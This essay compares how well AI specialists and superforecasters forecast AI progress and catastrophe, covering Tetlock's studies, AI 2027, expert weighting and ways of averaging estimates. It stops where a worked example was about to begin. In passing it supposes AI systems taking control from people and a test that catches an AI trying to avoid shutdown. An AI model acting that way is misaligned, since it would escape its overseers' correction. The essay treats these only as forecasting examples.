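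The superforecasters deserve credit for this shift, because people whose forecasts of AI progress were further from the truth should change their views more. The shift also makes the old comparison a weaker reason to dismiss their present forecasts, since their record on benchmarks reflects views that many of them no longer hold.

The forecast about ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability, is the one case where superforecasters are arguably the specialists, since they know more about forecasting than most of the experts do. They expected AI to win sooner than the experts did, but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to calling them "bullish". Many of them thought AI would pass the mark early because the test gives many systems repeated chances to beat the same human score from 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in this argument, since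 it sells superforecasters' work, but it is the kind of argument that people can make when they know a field well.

### Dates for human-level AI

The dates in the table may make AGI look closer than the panel expects, because they assume that it arrives before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80% chance. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. The definition of AGI is also demanding. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. A majority of the panel must also agree that such a system exists.

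Nobody can score these dates yet, but changes in such dates provide some evidence. In large surveys of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 in one survey to 2047 in the next, a year later. Sarma and colleagues report that the wording of such questions can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, so neither date deserves much trust. But a 13-year shift in one year suggests that recent progress surprised many people who build these systems.

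*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, considers why they should have any foresight, given how poorly Tetlock's experts forecast. It argues that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been very regular over long periods, and researchers could use similar trends in AI. This is a good reason to think AI progress is partly predictable, but a weaker reason to prefer specialists, because anyone can extend a published trend.

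A 2012 comparison that seemed to show specialists had nothing to add rested on an error in the data, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI predictions. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had compared published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and reported that those of experts and non-experts looked alike. People who doubt AI forecasts have often repeated this finding. Even a sound comparison with the same result would have shown only that the groups agreed, as the LEAP groups do now, and not how accurate either was.

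### Forecasts by AI risk researchers

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over programming and then become superintelligent during 2027. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who have spent years forecasting AI and its dangers. They made many concrete predictions so that readers could check them, and in early 2026 they checked the first ones themselves.

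The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, an event the scenario placed 20 months after publication would happen about 31 months after it.

AI 2027 overestimated the pace of some developments but not others. It predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by the middle of 2025, but the score rose only from 72% to 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation and AI's effect on the speed of AI research also fell short of the predictions. But OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and the scenario's authors judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on track.

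The overall grade depends on a good deal of judgment. The authors averaged by category because 7 of their 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally would have given an average of 75% and a median of 84%. Progress on METR's time horizon was at 66% of the pace shown in their published graph, but the graph contained an error. Measured against a central projection from their model, the figure was 104%. The authors explain these choices, but they were grading their own predictions.

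"AI 2027" predicted faster progress than occurred, while the panels predicted slower progress. The panels' most striking errors were larger. The virology result arrived within months when most forecasters had expected it to take five years or more, whereas at 65% of the predicted pace, the events in "AI 2027" would take about one and a half times as long as predicted. But this comparison is biased against the panels, because the institute highlighted their biggest surprises, while the 65% is an average. Nobody can give "AI 2027" a Brier score, because it is a scenario, which describes one course of events without saying how likely each step is.

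A survey of other people who worry about AI shows no such lean towards speed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who answered questions around the end of 2024. Three quarters of them gave a greater than 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Half expected such AI by 2030. These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

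| | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of three leading AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

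Two forecasts were almost exactly right, one was somewhat too high, and three were too low. The revenue forecast was the least accurate, partly because its starting figure was several months old. But revenue also grew nearly fivefold during 2025, which even the people who tend to expect the most from AI didn't foresee.

The forecasters were less consistent on questions about danger. OpenAI rated its models' risks on a scale from low to critical, and the forecasters gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise and a 65% chance that the rating for models' ability to act on their own would rise. Both rose, but so did the rating for biological and similar weapons, which they had given only a 30% chance of rising. They also expected 2% of Americans to call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem, but the figure was about 0.6%.

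These forecasters are a poor test of the effects of long immersion in AI, because most of those with experience in the field had five years or less. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 also scored about the same as those who expected it later, so the survey gives no reason to trust either side's timeline. The most useful individual case is Ajeya Cotra, who has worked for years on forecasting AI and its risks and came third out of the 421. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Her high placing could be partly luck, but it shows that someone can spend years on arguments about AI risk and still forecast the next twelve months well.

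Comparing these results with the XPT's doesn't show that worried people forecast AI better than superforecasters, because the two groups made their forecasts under different conditions. Participants in the Epoch survey forecast about one year ahead, at a time when language models were already improving fast. The XPT's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT existed and had to look nearly three years ahead. A fair comparison would require both groups to answer the same questions on the same day.

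The AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", has also revised its forecasts in both directions. During 2025 the group came to expect slower progress. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that new measurements then led it to expect faster progress again. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. Few of Tetlock's hedgehogs revised their views so readily. Kokotajlo's date can be checked about two decades sooner than the LEAP panel's median date for AGI.

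## How far does the political record apply to AI researchers?

Tetlock's findings suggest an argument against giving AI specialists' estimates of catastrophe any special weight:

1. In politics, specialists forecast little better than well-informed people from other fields.
2. A catastrophe from AI is at least as hard to forecast as politics.
3. Deep knowledge of a subject helps no more on hard questions than on easier ones.
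4. Therefore, years of immersion in AI, or in arguments about its dangers, deserve little extra weight.

On average, political specialists do not forecast much better than well-informed generalists. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, a conversation at an effective altruism conference, Tetlock says that educated dilettantes who follow public affairs are "not appreciably less accurate" than people immersed in the subject. But the average is a poor guide to any particular group. Knowledge of a field seems to have helped his foxes, who draw on many ideas, and hurt his hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea, and specialists in nuclear proliferation beat generalists.

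The choice of questions may also have helped the outsiders. According to Open Philanthropy, Tetlock picked questions that people could approach through base rates, such as whether the majority party in a stable democracy would still have its majority two elections later. Someone who knows how often majorities survive has much of the answer without knowing the country. Generalists lose one of their best tools when the question is whether humanity will survive building machines more capable than itself, because nobody knows how often a species survives doing so. That doesn't make specialists' forecasts any better.

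An AI catastrophe is plausibly at least as hard to forecast as political events, because the harm would depend partly on what governments do and partly on a technology that doesn't exist yet. But some shorter-term questions about AI are much easier, such as how much computing power companies will use to train next year's models.

The weakest step is the inference that deep knowledge helps less when a question is harder. Forecasting which countries will have nuclear weapons in 25 years sounds harder than forecasting an election, yet specialists had a clear advantage on the nuclear question. And if a question is so hard that specialists and generalists do equally badly, we have no reason to prefer the generalists' answer. The value of specialists' knowledge depends on how AI differs from politics, and on whether each difference helps specialists or generalists.

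### Feedback

Capabilities researchers get frequent feedback, because they can change how they train a model, test the result, and soon know whether the change helped. These are good conditions for developing skilled intuition about the next model, but researchers still have to wait three years to check a three-year forecast.

Experience with AI can also mislead people when nobody measures the results. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The programmers could see what the tools produced, but not how long the same work would have taken without the tools.

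Feedback therefore gives specialists an advantage in forecasting capabilities, though perhaps a smaller one than their years of experience suggest. Nobody has had feedback on forecasts of an AI catastrophe, because none has happened. Superforecasters are also less prepared than usual for catastrophe questions, since they developed their skills on questions that closed quickly and gave them regular scores.

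Tetlock instead looks for early signs of a distant outcome. For one scenario, widespread autonomous robotic warfare by 2025, specialists proposed signs and estimated how much more likely each would be if the world was heading toward that outcome than if it was not. They thought a robot would be 2.5 times as likely to complete an army navigation course untethered by 2020, and a drone twice as likely to beat a human pilot in a simulated dogfight. Someone who gave the scenario a 10% chance and then saw both signs should have raised that to 36%, if the signs were independent. Specialists supplied both the signs and the ratios, so the method's accuracy depends on their judgment.

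Some forecasts of serious harm are short-term. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates that 272 AI experts gave in late 2025, over three rounds in which they could read one another's reasons. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody takes new precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

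The experts gave the other six risks more than a 5% chance each. If all 24 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be about 89%. If they overlapped almost completely, it could be little more than 20%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore count strongly against the panel's estimates if the risks were independent, but hardly at all if they overlapped that much. The definition of catastrophe also includes civilization-scale damage to democratic norms, and people could argue indefinitely about whether that had happened. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

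### Years and decades

Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project were for one to six months ahead, according to Open Philanthropy. In 2022, XPT participants made forecasts about 2100, which is three times as far ahead as even Tetlock's 25-year forecasts.

A longer horizon doesn't clearly favor specialists or generalists. In Tetlock's first study, specialists and dilettantes both did worse on more distant events. Over 25 years, the accuracy of proliferation specialists held up better than that of generalists, but specialists in borders didn't have this advantage.

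In the *Fireside Chat*, Tetlock says that people can predict some things far ahead if they have a very strong science, and mentions climate change as a case where people argue this. Climate scientists can check parts of their models against past temperatures, but AI risk researchers have no comparably tested theory of what highly capable systems would do.

Many AI risk researchers expect the decisive events within years rather than near the end of the century. If they are right, their horizon is close to that of Tetlock's first study, and others will soon be able to check some of their forecasts. If the events don't come that soon, the researchers will resemble those of his experts who predicted a great upheaval but were badly wrong about the date.

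### When "no change" is a bad forecast

Predicting no change works well in politics because most governments and borders stay the same from one year to the next. But Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading AI models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. A person who predicted no change over three years would have been wrong by a factor of at least 64, while someone who extended the trend would have been roughly right.

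This difference favors specialists over generalists who start from the status quo, and the 2022 benchmark forecasts fit that pattern. But learning that a quantity follows a trend takes little expertise. Deep knowledge would be more valuable for judging when a trend will end, and there is little evidence that AI specialists can do this.

The effects of a technology can also change much more slowly than the technology itself. Sarma and colleagues point out that electricity took decades to produce a measurable rise in productivity. A forecaster could be right to extend the trend in computing power and to expect little change in the economy over the same few years. Specialists' habits might therefore suit questions about capabilities, while superforecasters' habits might suit questions about consequences.

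The no-change rule has correctly predicted human survival every year so far, but this record is very weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to observe a failure.

### How many non-events would it take?

The superforecasters' final median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. If AI has not caused extinction by then, that would be only weak evidence for the superforecasters' estimate. They gave that outcome a 99.62% chance and the experts gave it 97%, so it would favor the superforecasters by a factor of 0.9962 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.027.

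Suppose we could watch many independent periods like this one, with the same two forecasts for each. After *n* periods without an extinction, the evidence would favor the lower forecast by 1.027 multiplied by itself *n* times. To reach 20 to 1, we would need:

*n* = ln 20 ÷ ln 1.027 ≈ 112

The period from 2022 to 2100 is 78 years long, so 112 such periods in a row would last more than 8,700 years. We could instead look for 112 separate dangers to which the two groups gave these same probabilities, but that many would be hard to find, and they wouldn't be independent.

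An extinction would be much stronger evidence than a non-event, because the experts thought it about eight times as likely. But then nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Here is how the problem compares with an ordinary political question and with the XPT's question about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity:

| Two forecasts | Non-events needed to favor the lower one by 20 to 1 | How strongly one event favors the higher one |
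|---|---|---|
| 30% and 60% (a political question) | 6 | 2 to 1 |
| 2% and 12% (catastrophe from AI) | 28 | 6 to 1 |
| 0.38% and 3% (extinction from AI) | 112 | 8 to 1 |

The case for deferring to superforecasters rests on their scores, and it is weaker for rare events because no realistic number of scored questions could show whether 0.38% is closer to the truth than 3%. Rarity alone doesn't favor either specialists or generalists.

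### Taleb's objection

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, thinks forecasting tournaments are the wrong tool for dangers like this. He, Bar-Yam and Cirillo argued this during the COVID-19 pandemic in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020). Deaths from pandemics and wars have a "fat tail", meaning that rare, enormous values can account for most of the total. The average over a thousand past outbreaks may be a poor guide, because the next one could kill more people than all of them combined. Taleb and his co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade" because it estimates the probability that an event will cross a threshold, when the danger lies in how far past the threshold it might go.

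Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put this into a formula:

expected harm from events above a threshold = threshold × probability of exceeding it + an extra term

The extra term adds up the probabilities of exceeding every higher level. Suppose a forecaster correctly says there is a 1% chance of a war that kills more than a million people. Multiplying the two numbers gives 10,000 expected deaths. If a war twice as deadly is always a quarter as likely, the true figure is 20,000. But if doubling the deaths makes a war only about 30% less likely, the true figure is about 1.8 million, even if no war can kill more than 8 billion people. The forecaster's 1% is correct in both cases, so a government can't use it to tell which one it faces.

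Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the tournaments were never meant to measure such tails. IARPA wanted better answers to short-term questions, and its question writers chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and his coauthors see the two approaches as complementary, since better forecasters can catch more real dangers with fewer false alarms, while Taleb's argument is about how many false alarms society should accept.

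Tetlock, Lu and Mellers also argue that Taleb can't avoid using probabilities. Someone can always tell a story in which a new technology, such as genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider, destroys the world. Taleb agrees that some of these claims are frivolous, but dismissing one requires judging how unlikely it is. They ask what a prudent president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his estimate of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

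They concede, however, that their methods probably help less as events become rarer. By their own rough figures, superforecasters answering ordinary questions can give warning of half the events that happen if they accept false alarms in 16% of the cases where nothing happens, while regular forecasters have to accept 31%. If half of the possible events happen, about 76% of the superforecasters' warnings are correct, compared with 62% of the regular forecasters'. If only one in a thousand happens and both groups tell the cases apart as well as before, about one in 320 of the superforecasters' warnings is correct, compared with one in 620 of the regular forecasters'.

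Taleb and colleagues deny that the approaches complement each other. They say that skill at forecasting an event's probability provides no information about the harm it would cause, and they doubt that refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any decision.

Taleb's point about severity is strong for wars and pandemics but much weaker for human extinction. If we count only deaths among people alive at the time, extinction has a fixed toll, so there is no further severity to estimate. A catastrophe in the XPT had to kill at least a tenth of humanity, so its toll could be at most ten times the threshold. The problem of rarity remains, and Tetlock and his co-authors accept it. Rarity is a reason to rely less on the superforecasters' record, but not a reason to favor AI specialists, who also state single probabilities and have no comparable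 record. Taleb prefers extreme value theory, which uses past extremes to estimate how quickly larger ones become rarer, but AI has caused no catastrophes on this scale from which to make such an estimate.

Taleb and colleagues also note that a forecast can change what happens. In June 2020, Anthony Fauci, then the leading infectious disease official in the United States, said that infections could reach 100,000 a day. They read this as a warning of what would happen without action, not as a prediction to be scored. If warnings about AI lead to precautions and no disaster follows, the warnings may have been mistaken or may have worked. Optimistic forecasts can also change events, as Sarma and colleagues note, by attracting money that speeds up development. An American professor forecasting Quebec's future in 1992 had no such influence. This difference favors neither group, but it lets AI risk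 researchers explain a failed warning by saying that it helped prevent the disaster, which is sometimes true but always hard to check.

### What each kind of specialist knows

Capabilities researchers know how to build AI systems and what makes them improve. AI risk researchers know the arguments that capable systems might do great harm, and the evidence for and against those arguments. But the chance of catastrophe also depends on how governments and companies respond, and expertise in AI doesn't by itself make either kind of researcher an expert on that.

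AI specialists are dilettantes in Tetlock's sense on this part of the problem, so his findings apply to them directly. They would probably forecast a government's reaction about as well as a political scientist would. Superforecasters might do better than either, since they earned their records on questions of this kind, though over much shorter periods. Working in government doesn't guarantee good judgment about it. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) examined over 60,000 probability estimates by nearly 2,000 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and found that the officials were overconfident.

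Treisman's idea of causal regularity suggests that specialists should have an advantage where similar causes reliably have similar effects. More computing power has repeatedly improved AI models, so this part of the problem is fairly regular. Researchers can also repeat experiments on the behavior of current systems, but they don't know how far the results will apply to much more capable ones. Political reactions are the least regular, because the same accident might lead one country to pass strict laws and another to build AI faster.

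Sarma and colleagues rank signals of AI progress in a similar order, based on their consistency and independence. They rate trends in computing power as highly robust, continued model improvement with scale as moderately robust, and forecasts of economic impact as weak.

The two sides disagree least about the most regular part. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the worried participants and the skeptics were almost equally sure that very capable AI would arrive by 2100. Suppose one person gives capable AI a 90% chance of arriving, a 50% chance of seeking power if it does, and a 50% chance that people then fail to stop it. Her estimate of disaster is 22.5%. Another person also starts with 90% but gives the next two steps 5% and 10%, for an estimate of 0.45%. If a capabilities researcher persuaded both to raise the 90% to 100%, their estimates would rise to 25% and 0.5%.

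Capabilities researchers therefore do have an advantage, but it has little bearing on this disagreement. AI risk researchers have studied the middle step more than anyone else, and if deep knowledge helps people forecast catastrophe at all, it should help most with that step. So far, nobody has a record of accurate forecasts on it.

### People who were already worried

According to Open Philanthropy, each expert in Tetlock's first study made forecasts for four countries, two inside their specialty and two outside it. Most of these specialists had chosen a region or a subject, and a person can become an expert on Canada, for example, without first believing that Quebec will secede.

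Many AI risk researchers took up the subject because they already thought the danger was serious. Good figures on how many are hard to find, though a large share of XPT experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, which fits this account. If most people in a field thought before joining that the chance of disaster was at least 10%, a median of 15% in a survey ten years later would mostly reflect who joined. Changes in people's estimates after they joined would be more informative, particularly among those who started out doubtful.

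Averaging the researchers' estimates doesn't solve this problem. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting communities and AI companies have overlapping social networks and incentives, which can lead their members to make the same mistakes.

The other groups aren't random samples either. Someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible, or that building it would be suicidal, is less likely to make a career of building it. Superforecasters earned the title on questions where the status quo usually held, which may have favored people who expect little to change.

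People who enter a field because they are worried can still be right. Some people presumably study dangerous viruses because the viruses alarm them. Tetlock and colleagues note that microbiology textbooks warned of a pandemic like COVID-19 twenty years before it happened. Many proliferation specialists probably also entered their field because they were worried, yet they didn't exaggerate the danger in their forecasts. This self-selection is a slight reason to favor outsiders' estimates. It justifies giving less weight to agreement among AI risk researchers, but not to their arguments, which others can examine.

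### Are AI risk researchers hedgehogs?

The worst forecasts in Tetlock's research came from hedgehogs with extreme views making long-range predictions in their own fields. An AI risk researcher who gives a high chance of extinction is also making a long-range prediction in her own field, and others consider her view extreme. Like a hedgehog, she may also base her case on one large idea, for instance that a system much more intelligent than people would eventually take control from them.

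This is a reason for suspicion, but not enough to classify her, because a fox can also accept a large theory if she keeps testing it against other theories. No one seems to have published results for AI risk researchers on Tetlock's questionnaire or his other tests of thinking style.

The best evidence would come from repeating Tetlock's test of belief revision with AI researchers. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure of her theory of AI danger. She gives an 80% chance that tests will catch an AI system trying to avoid shutdown in a specified way by a certain date if her theory is right, and a 20% chance if a rival theory is right. The date passes without such a result. Her odds should fall from 9:1 to 2.25:1, or 69% confidence. If she made only the same fraction of the required change as Tetlock's average hedgehog, she would still be 86% sure.

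The AI Futures Project readily revises its dates, which is some evidence that its members aren't hedgehogs. But a person can revise the date of a disaster many times without reconsidering whether it will happen, so these revisions are better evidence about how the group forecasts capabilities than about how it judges danger.

The same test applies to skeptics who rely on one large theory. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that today's language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world, aren't grounded in the senses and can't plan. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long doubted how far deep learning, the method behind these models, can go. Others rely on the rule that new technologies always change the world slowly. Each of these ideas could explain a great deal, but could also lead a person to dismiss evidence against it.

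Sarma and colleagues say both sides expect higher benchmark scores, so those scores alone won't test these theories. They suggest watching whether larger models do well on unfamiliar kinds of reasoning, questions of cause and effect, and long, multi-step tasks. A skeptic should say in advance how well a model would have to do before she lost confidence. People with a large theory aren't always dogmatic about dates. In 2024, for example, LeCun wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and added that it could take much longer.

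### The superforecasters' record

Superforecasters have shown that they can forecast short-term political and economic events, and their skill might carry over to AI catastrophe. But Tetlock and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had tested whether their methods of choosing and training forecasters produce teams that can handle extreme risks. Their critics, they write, argue that it may take centuries to find out who is well calibrated about such risks. Karger and colleagues say no one knows how best to combine generalists with specialists on these questions. They suggest training all participants to estimate probabilities below 1%, because even experienced professionals would otherwise be unprepared.

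Ordinary tournaments give forecasters almost no practice at distinguishing between small probabilities. If an event has a 0.1% chance and a forecaster says 1%, she is wrong by a factor of ten, but her expected Brier score worsens by less than 0.0001. She could make this mistake on hundreds of questions and still finish in the top 2%. So selecting people by their tournament scores could hardly have identified those who can tell a 3% risk of extinction from a 0.38% one.

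## How much weight should years of immersion carry?

A government deciding how much to spend on AI safety has to use some estimate of the danger, even though nobody has shown they can forecast extinction. It could take the superforecasters' figure, take the specialists', average the two, or ignore who gave each figure and judge the reasons behind it.

### Four policies

Superforecasters are the only people in the dispute who earned their standing by forecasting accurately. Specialists' standing comes from degrees, publications and jobs, which did little for accuracy in Tetlock's first study. The mathematician Roger Cooke, who has spent decades scoring technical experts, likewise wrote in the magazine Resources that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status. But the superforecasters' record covers ordinary events over short periods. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris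 published, Karger said there is very little research on whether anyone forecasts very unlikely events accurately. He said that if people can't tell a risk of 1% from one in a million, the true risk may be lower than the estimates.

The case for deferring to specialists is that AI may be changing too fast for anyone else to follow. Superforecasters built their track record in what Karger calls "regular times", and he thinks someone who believes those times are over could reasonably prefer the people at the frontier. But specialists disagree, and the worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project gave much higher risk estimates than the XPT's AI experts. A reader who wants to defer to specialists must therefore first decide which ones to believe, and that takes the kind of judgment she hoped to avoid.

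Averaging the two groups' estimates cancels some of the error in both, and it can be done without deciding which group is better. Karger still warns against it, because it relies on the truth lying somewhere between the two groups, and both could be wrong in the same direction. The result also depends on who is invited, since adding a third group would move the average even if nothing about AI had changed.

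A reader who judges the reasons for an estimate doesn't have to rank people, and she can see which facts the estimate depends on and change it when they change. But weighing arguments about AI is a kind of forecasting, and an outsider will probably be worse at it than either group. She also hears an uneven selection of arguments, because people who think AI is dangerous have spent years writing down their case, while many who disagree have never thought it worth replying.

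I don't expect any one of these policies to suit every claim. Anyone with some patience can check what happened in a published experiment on an AI system, so it hardly matters who reports it. But whether a far more capable system would behave the same way is a matter of judgment, so the reader has to consider who is making that judgment.

### What the choice changes

The XPT's medians for extinction from AI by 2100 were 3% for the AI experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. One way to combine them is to average their log odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 0.0309 and 0.0038, the square root of their product is 0.0109, and that converts back to a probability of about 1.1%. Here is how the answer depends on the weights and on the method:

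| Weight on specialists | Averaging log odds | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38% | 0.38% |
| One quarter | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Half | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Three quarters | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| All | 3% | 3% |

A plain average is right if one of the two figures is correct and each is equally likely to be the correct one. The overall risk is then half of 3% plus half of 0.38%, or about 1.7%. Averaging log odds makes more sense if both groups are roughly estimating the same risk, and an estimate three times too high is about as likely as one three times too low.

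Averaging probabilities and averaging log odds differ most when one side is extremely confident. If the superforecasters had said one in a million, the plain average would be 1.5%, but averaging log odds would give less than 0.02%. Anyone who uses log odds should therefore have good reason to think that the people giving tiny probabilities can tell one tiny probability from another.

Neither method can give an answer outside the range of the two estimates, but the right answer is sometimes outside it. Suppose both groups started from a risk of 0.1% and raised it because of entirely separate evidence. Someone with both sets of evidence should then estimate about 11%. If both groups had instead started from 10% and lowered it, that person should estimate about 0.1%. Tetlock and colleagues explain that combining separate evidence requires knowing where people started, and that researchers often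 use the base rate as the starting point. However, there is no agreed base rate for extinction from AI.

They also compared plain averaging with a more elaborate method that estimates how much separate information the forecasters have. On their nuclear and border questions, the elaborate method did better at 5 and 10 years, but the plain average did slightly better at 25. They suggest that most of the disagreement in the 25-year forecasts was noise, which averaging removes. This slightly favors simple methods for forecasts about 2100.

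The choice of weights may not affect the decision, so it makes sense to check that first. Karger recommends trying both 0.3% and 3% to see whether the conclusion changes. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of extinction but cause 50 million deaths by delaying medical advances. With 8 billion people alive, it would save an expected 15 million lives on the superforecasters' estimate and 120 million on the specialists'. Giving the two equal weight yields 43 million if we average the log odds and 68 million if we average the probabilities, so only the second method favors the precaution. If the delay caused only 5 million deaths, the precaution would be worth taking on any of these estimates, and we wouldn't need to decide whom to trust.

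### Why thirty people can count as two

A survey in which 30 specialists agree looks much stronger than one specialist's opinion. How much stronger depends on whether they would make the same mistakes. Suppose that everyone's errors have the same variance, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*. The average of *n* forecasts is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

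effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Forecasters | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 30 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| 300 | 300 | 9.7 | 2.0 |

If the correlation (*r*) between people's errors is 0.5, 30 people count as about two independent people, and surveying another 270 adds almost nothing. The effective number can't exceed 1 ÷ *r*, however many people take part.

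AI risk researchers have often read the same books, attended the same conferences and learned the subject from one another, so a mistake in a widely shared argument would affect most of them. Superforecasters share habits too, and many start from the status quo and discuss questions on the same forum. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging the forecasts of the 89 superforecasters in the XPT would be only about as accurate as averaging two forecasts with independent errors.

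This is a good argument for consulting both groups. If the specialists' errors were unrelated to the superforecasters', 30 of each would count as nearly four independent forecasters, whereas 60 specialists would still count as about two. The benefit would be smaller if both groups made some of the same mistakes, such as relying on the same earlier estimates.

Nobody knows the real value of *r* for extinction forecasts, because measuring it requires knowing people's errors. On technical questions it may be low. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, cite research finding that very few experts' errors were strongly correlated in older studies. But those experts answered many separate questions, while a forecast of extinction may depend on one or two assumptions that a whole group accepts.

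Agreement alone doesn't show that people copied one another. Astronomers agree about the date of the next eclipse because their theory works. It helps to ask how people came to agree, because ten researchers who reached similar conclusions from different experiments deserve more weight than a hundred who found the same essay convincing.

### Weighting experts by test questions

Cooke developed a method for giving experts unequal weights without relying on their reputations. Governments and scientists have used it for questions about nuclear safety, ice sheets and a volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Experts first answer test questions from their own field that the organizers can already answer or soon will. For each quantity, they give a low figure with a 5% chance of being too high, a middle figure equally likely to be too high or too low, and a high figure with a 5% chance of being too low.

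Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as she did by chance. On 20 questions, about one answer should fall below her low figure, nine between her low and middle figures, nine between her middle and high figures, and one above her high figure. If the answers split exactly this way, her score is 1. If six fall outside her ranges, three at each end, and the rest divide evenly around her middle figures, her score is about 0.10. With ten outside, five at each end, it is about 0.0001.

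The organizers multiply each expert's calibration score by a score for informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges, and use the product to weight the expert's answers to the questions they care about. They can exclude anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off. Because calibration scores differ so much, one or two people often get most of the weight.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that in an early experiment, teachers at a technical training institution did significantly better than their students on technical questions, in both calibration and informativeness. The same paper criticizes the early comparisons of Cooke's method with equal weighting. Cooke's method won 44 out of 45, but researchers judged the results by the method's own formula, on the same questions they had used to set the experts' weights.

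Later tests set the weights on some questions and scored the results on others. Cooke and his co-authors did this for 49 studies with 530 experts, using about 80% of each study's test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the results. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 42 of the 49 studies. The performance-weighted forecasts were more informative but slightly less well calibrated, with an average calibration score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weighting.

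Some of the improvement that people credit to weighting experts by performance comes from asking them for ranges. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. Their middle estimates averaged 533, but combining their full ranges gave a middle estimate close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across all the studies, the typical error from averaging middle estimates was 1.46 times the error from combining ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error from combining them with performance weights. Switching from equal weights to performance weights therefore reduced the error by only about 12%.

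The differences in skill between experts were still real. When Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned answers among the members of each panel, they almost never got differences as large as the actual ones. But these researchers are the method's main advocates, and others doubt that anyone can set the weights reliably. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites this objection and notes that equal weights avoid the problem.

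Test questions can also overlap. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that one surprise affecting many questions can make a well-calibrated expert look incompetent. In three social science studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 test questions held only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

For AI catastrophe, the hardest part is finding suitable test questions. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) could test its experts on past changes in food prices because they were forecasting future ones. There are no past AI catastrophes to ask about. Organizers could ask about benchmark scores, AI incidents or accidents with other technologies instead, but their choice could determine which forecasters get the most weight. The XPT's four AI benchmark questions would favor the specialists, its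 climate questions would favor the superforecasters, and all 38 scored questions together would favor neither.

Participants' accuracy on those 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so even perfect weights based on that accuracy should leave the average estimate about where it was.

### Giving each part to the people who know it

A reader can split the question into parts and weight the groups differently on each. For extinction from AI, she might ask whether very capable systems will arrive by 2100, whether they will pursue harmful aims if they do, and whether people will then fail to contain them. She would give the most weight to capabilities researchers on the first part and to AI risk researchers on the second, and would give more weight to superforecasters and specialists in politics and security on the third.

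These invented figures show how it works:

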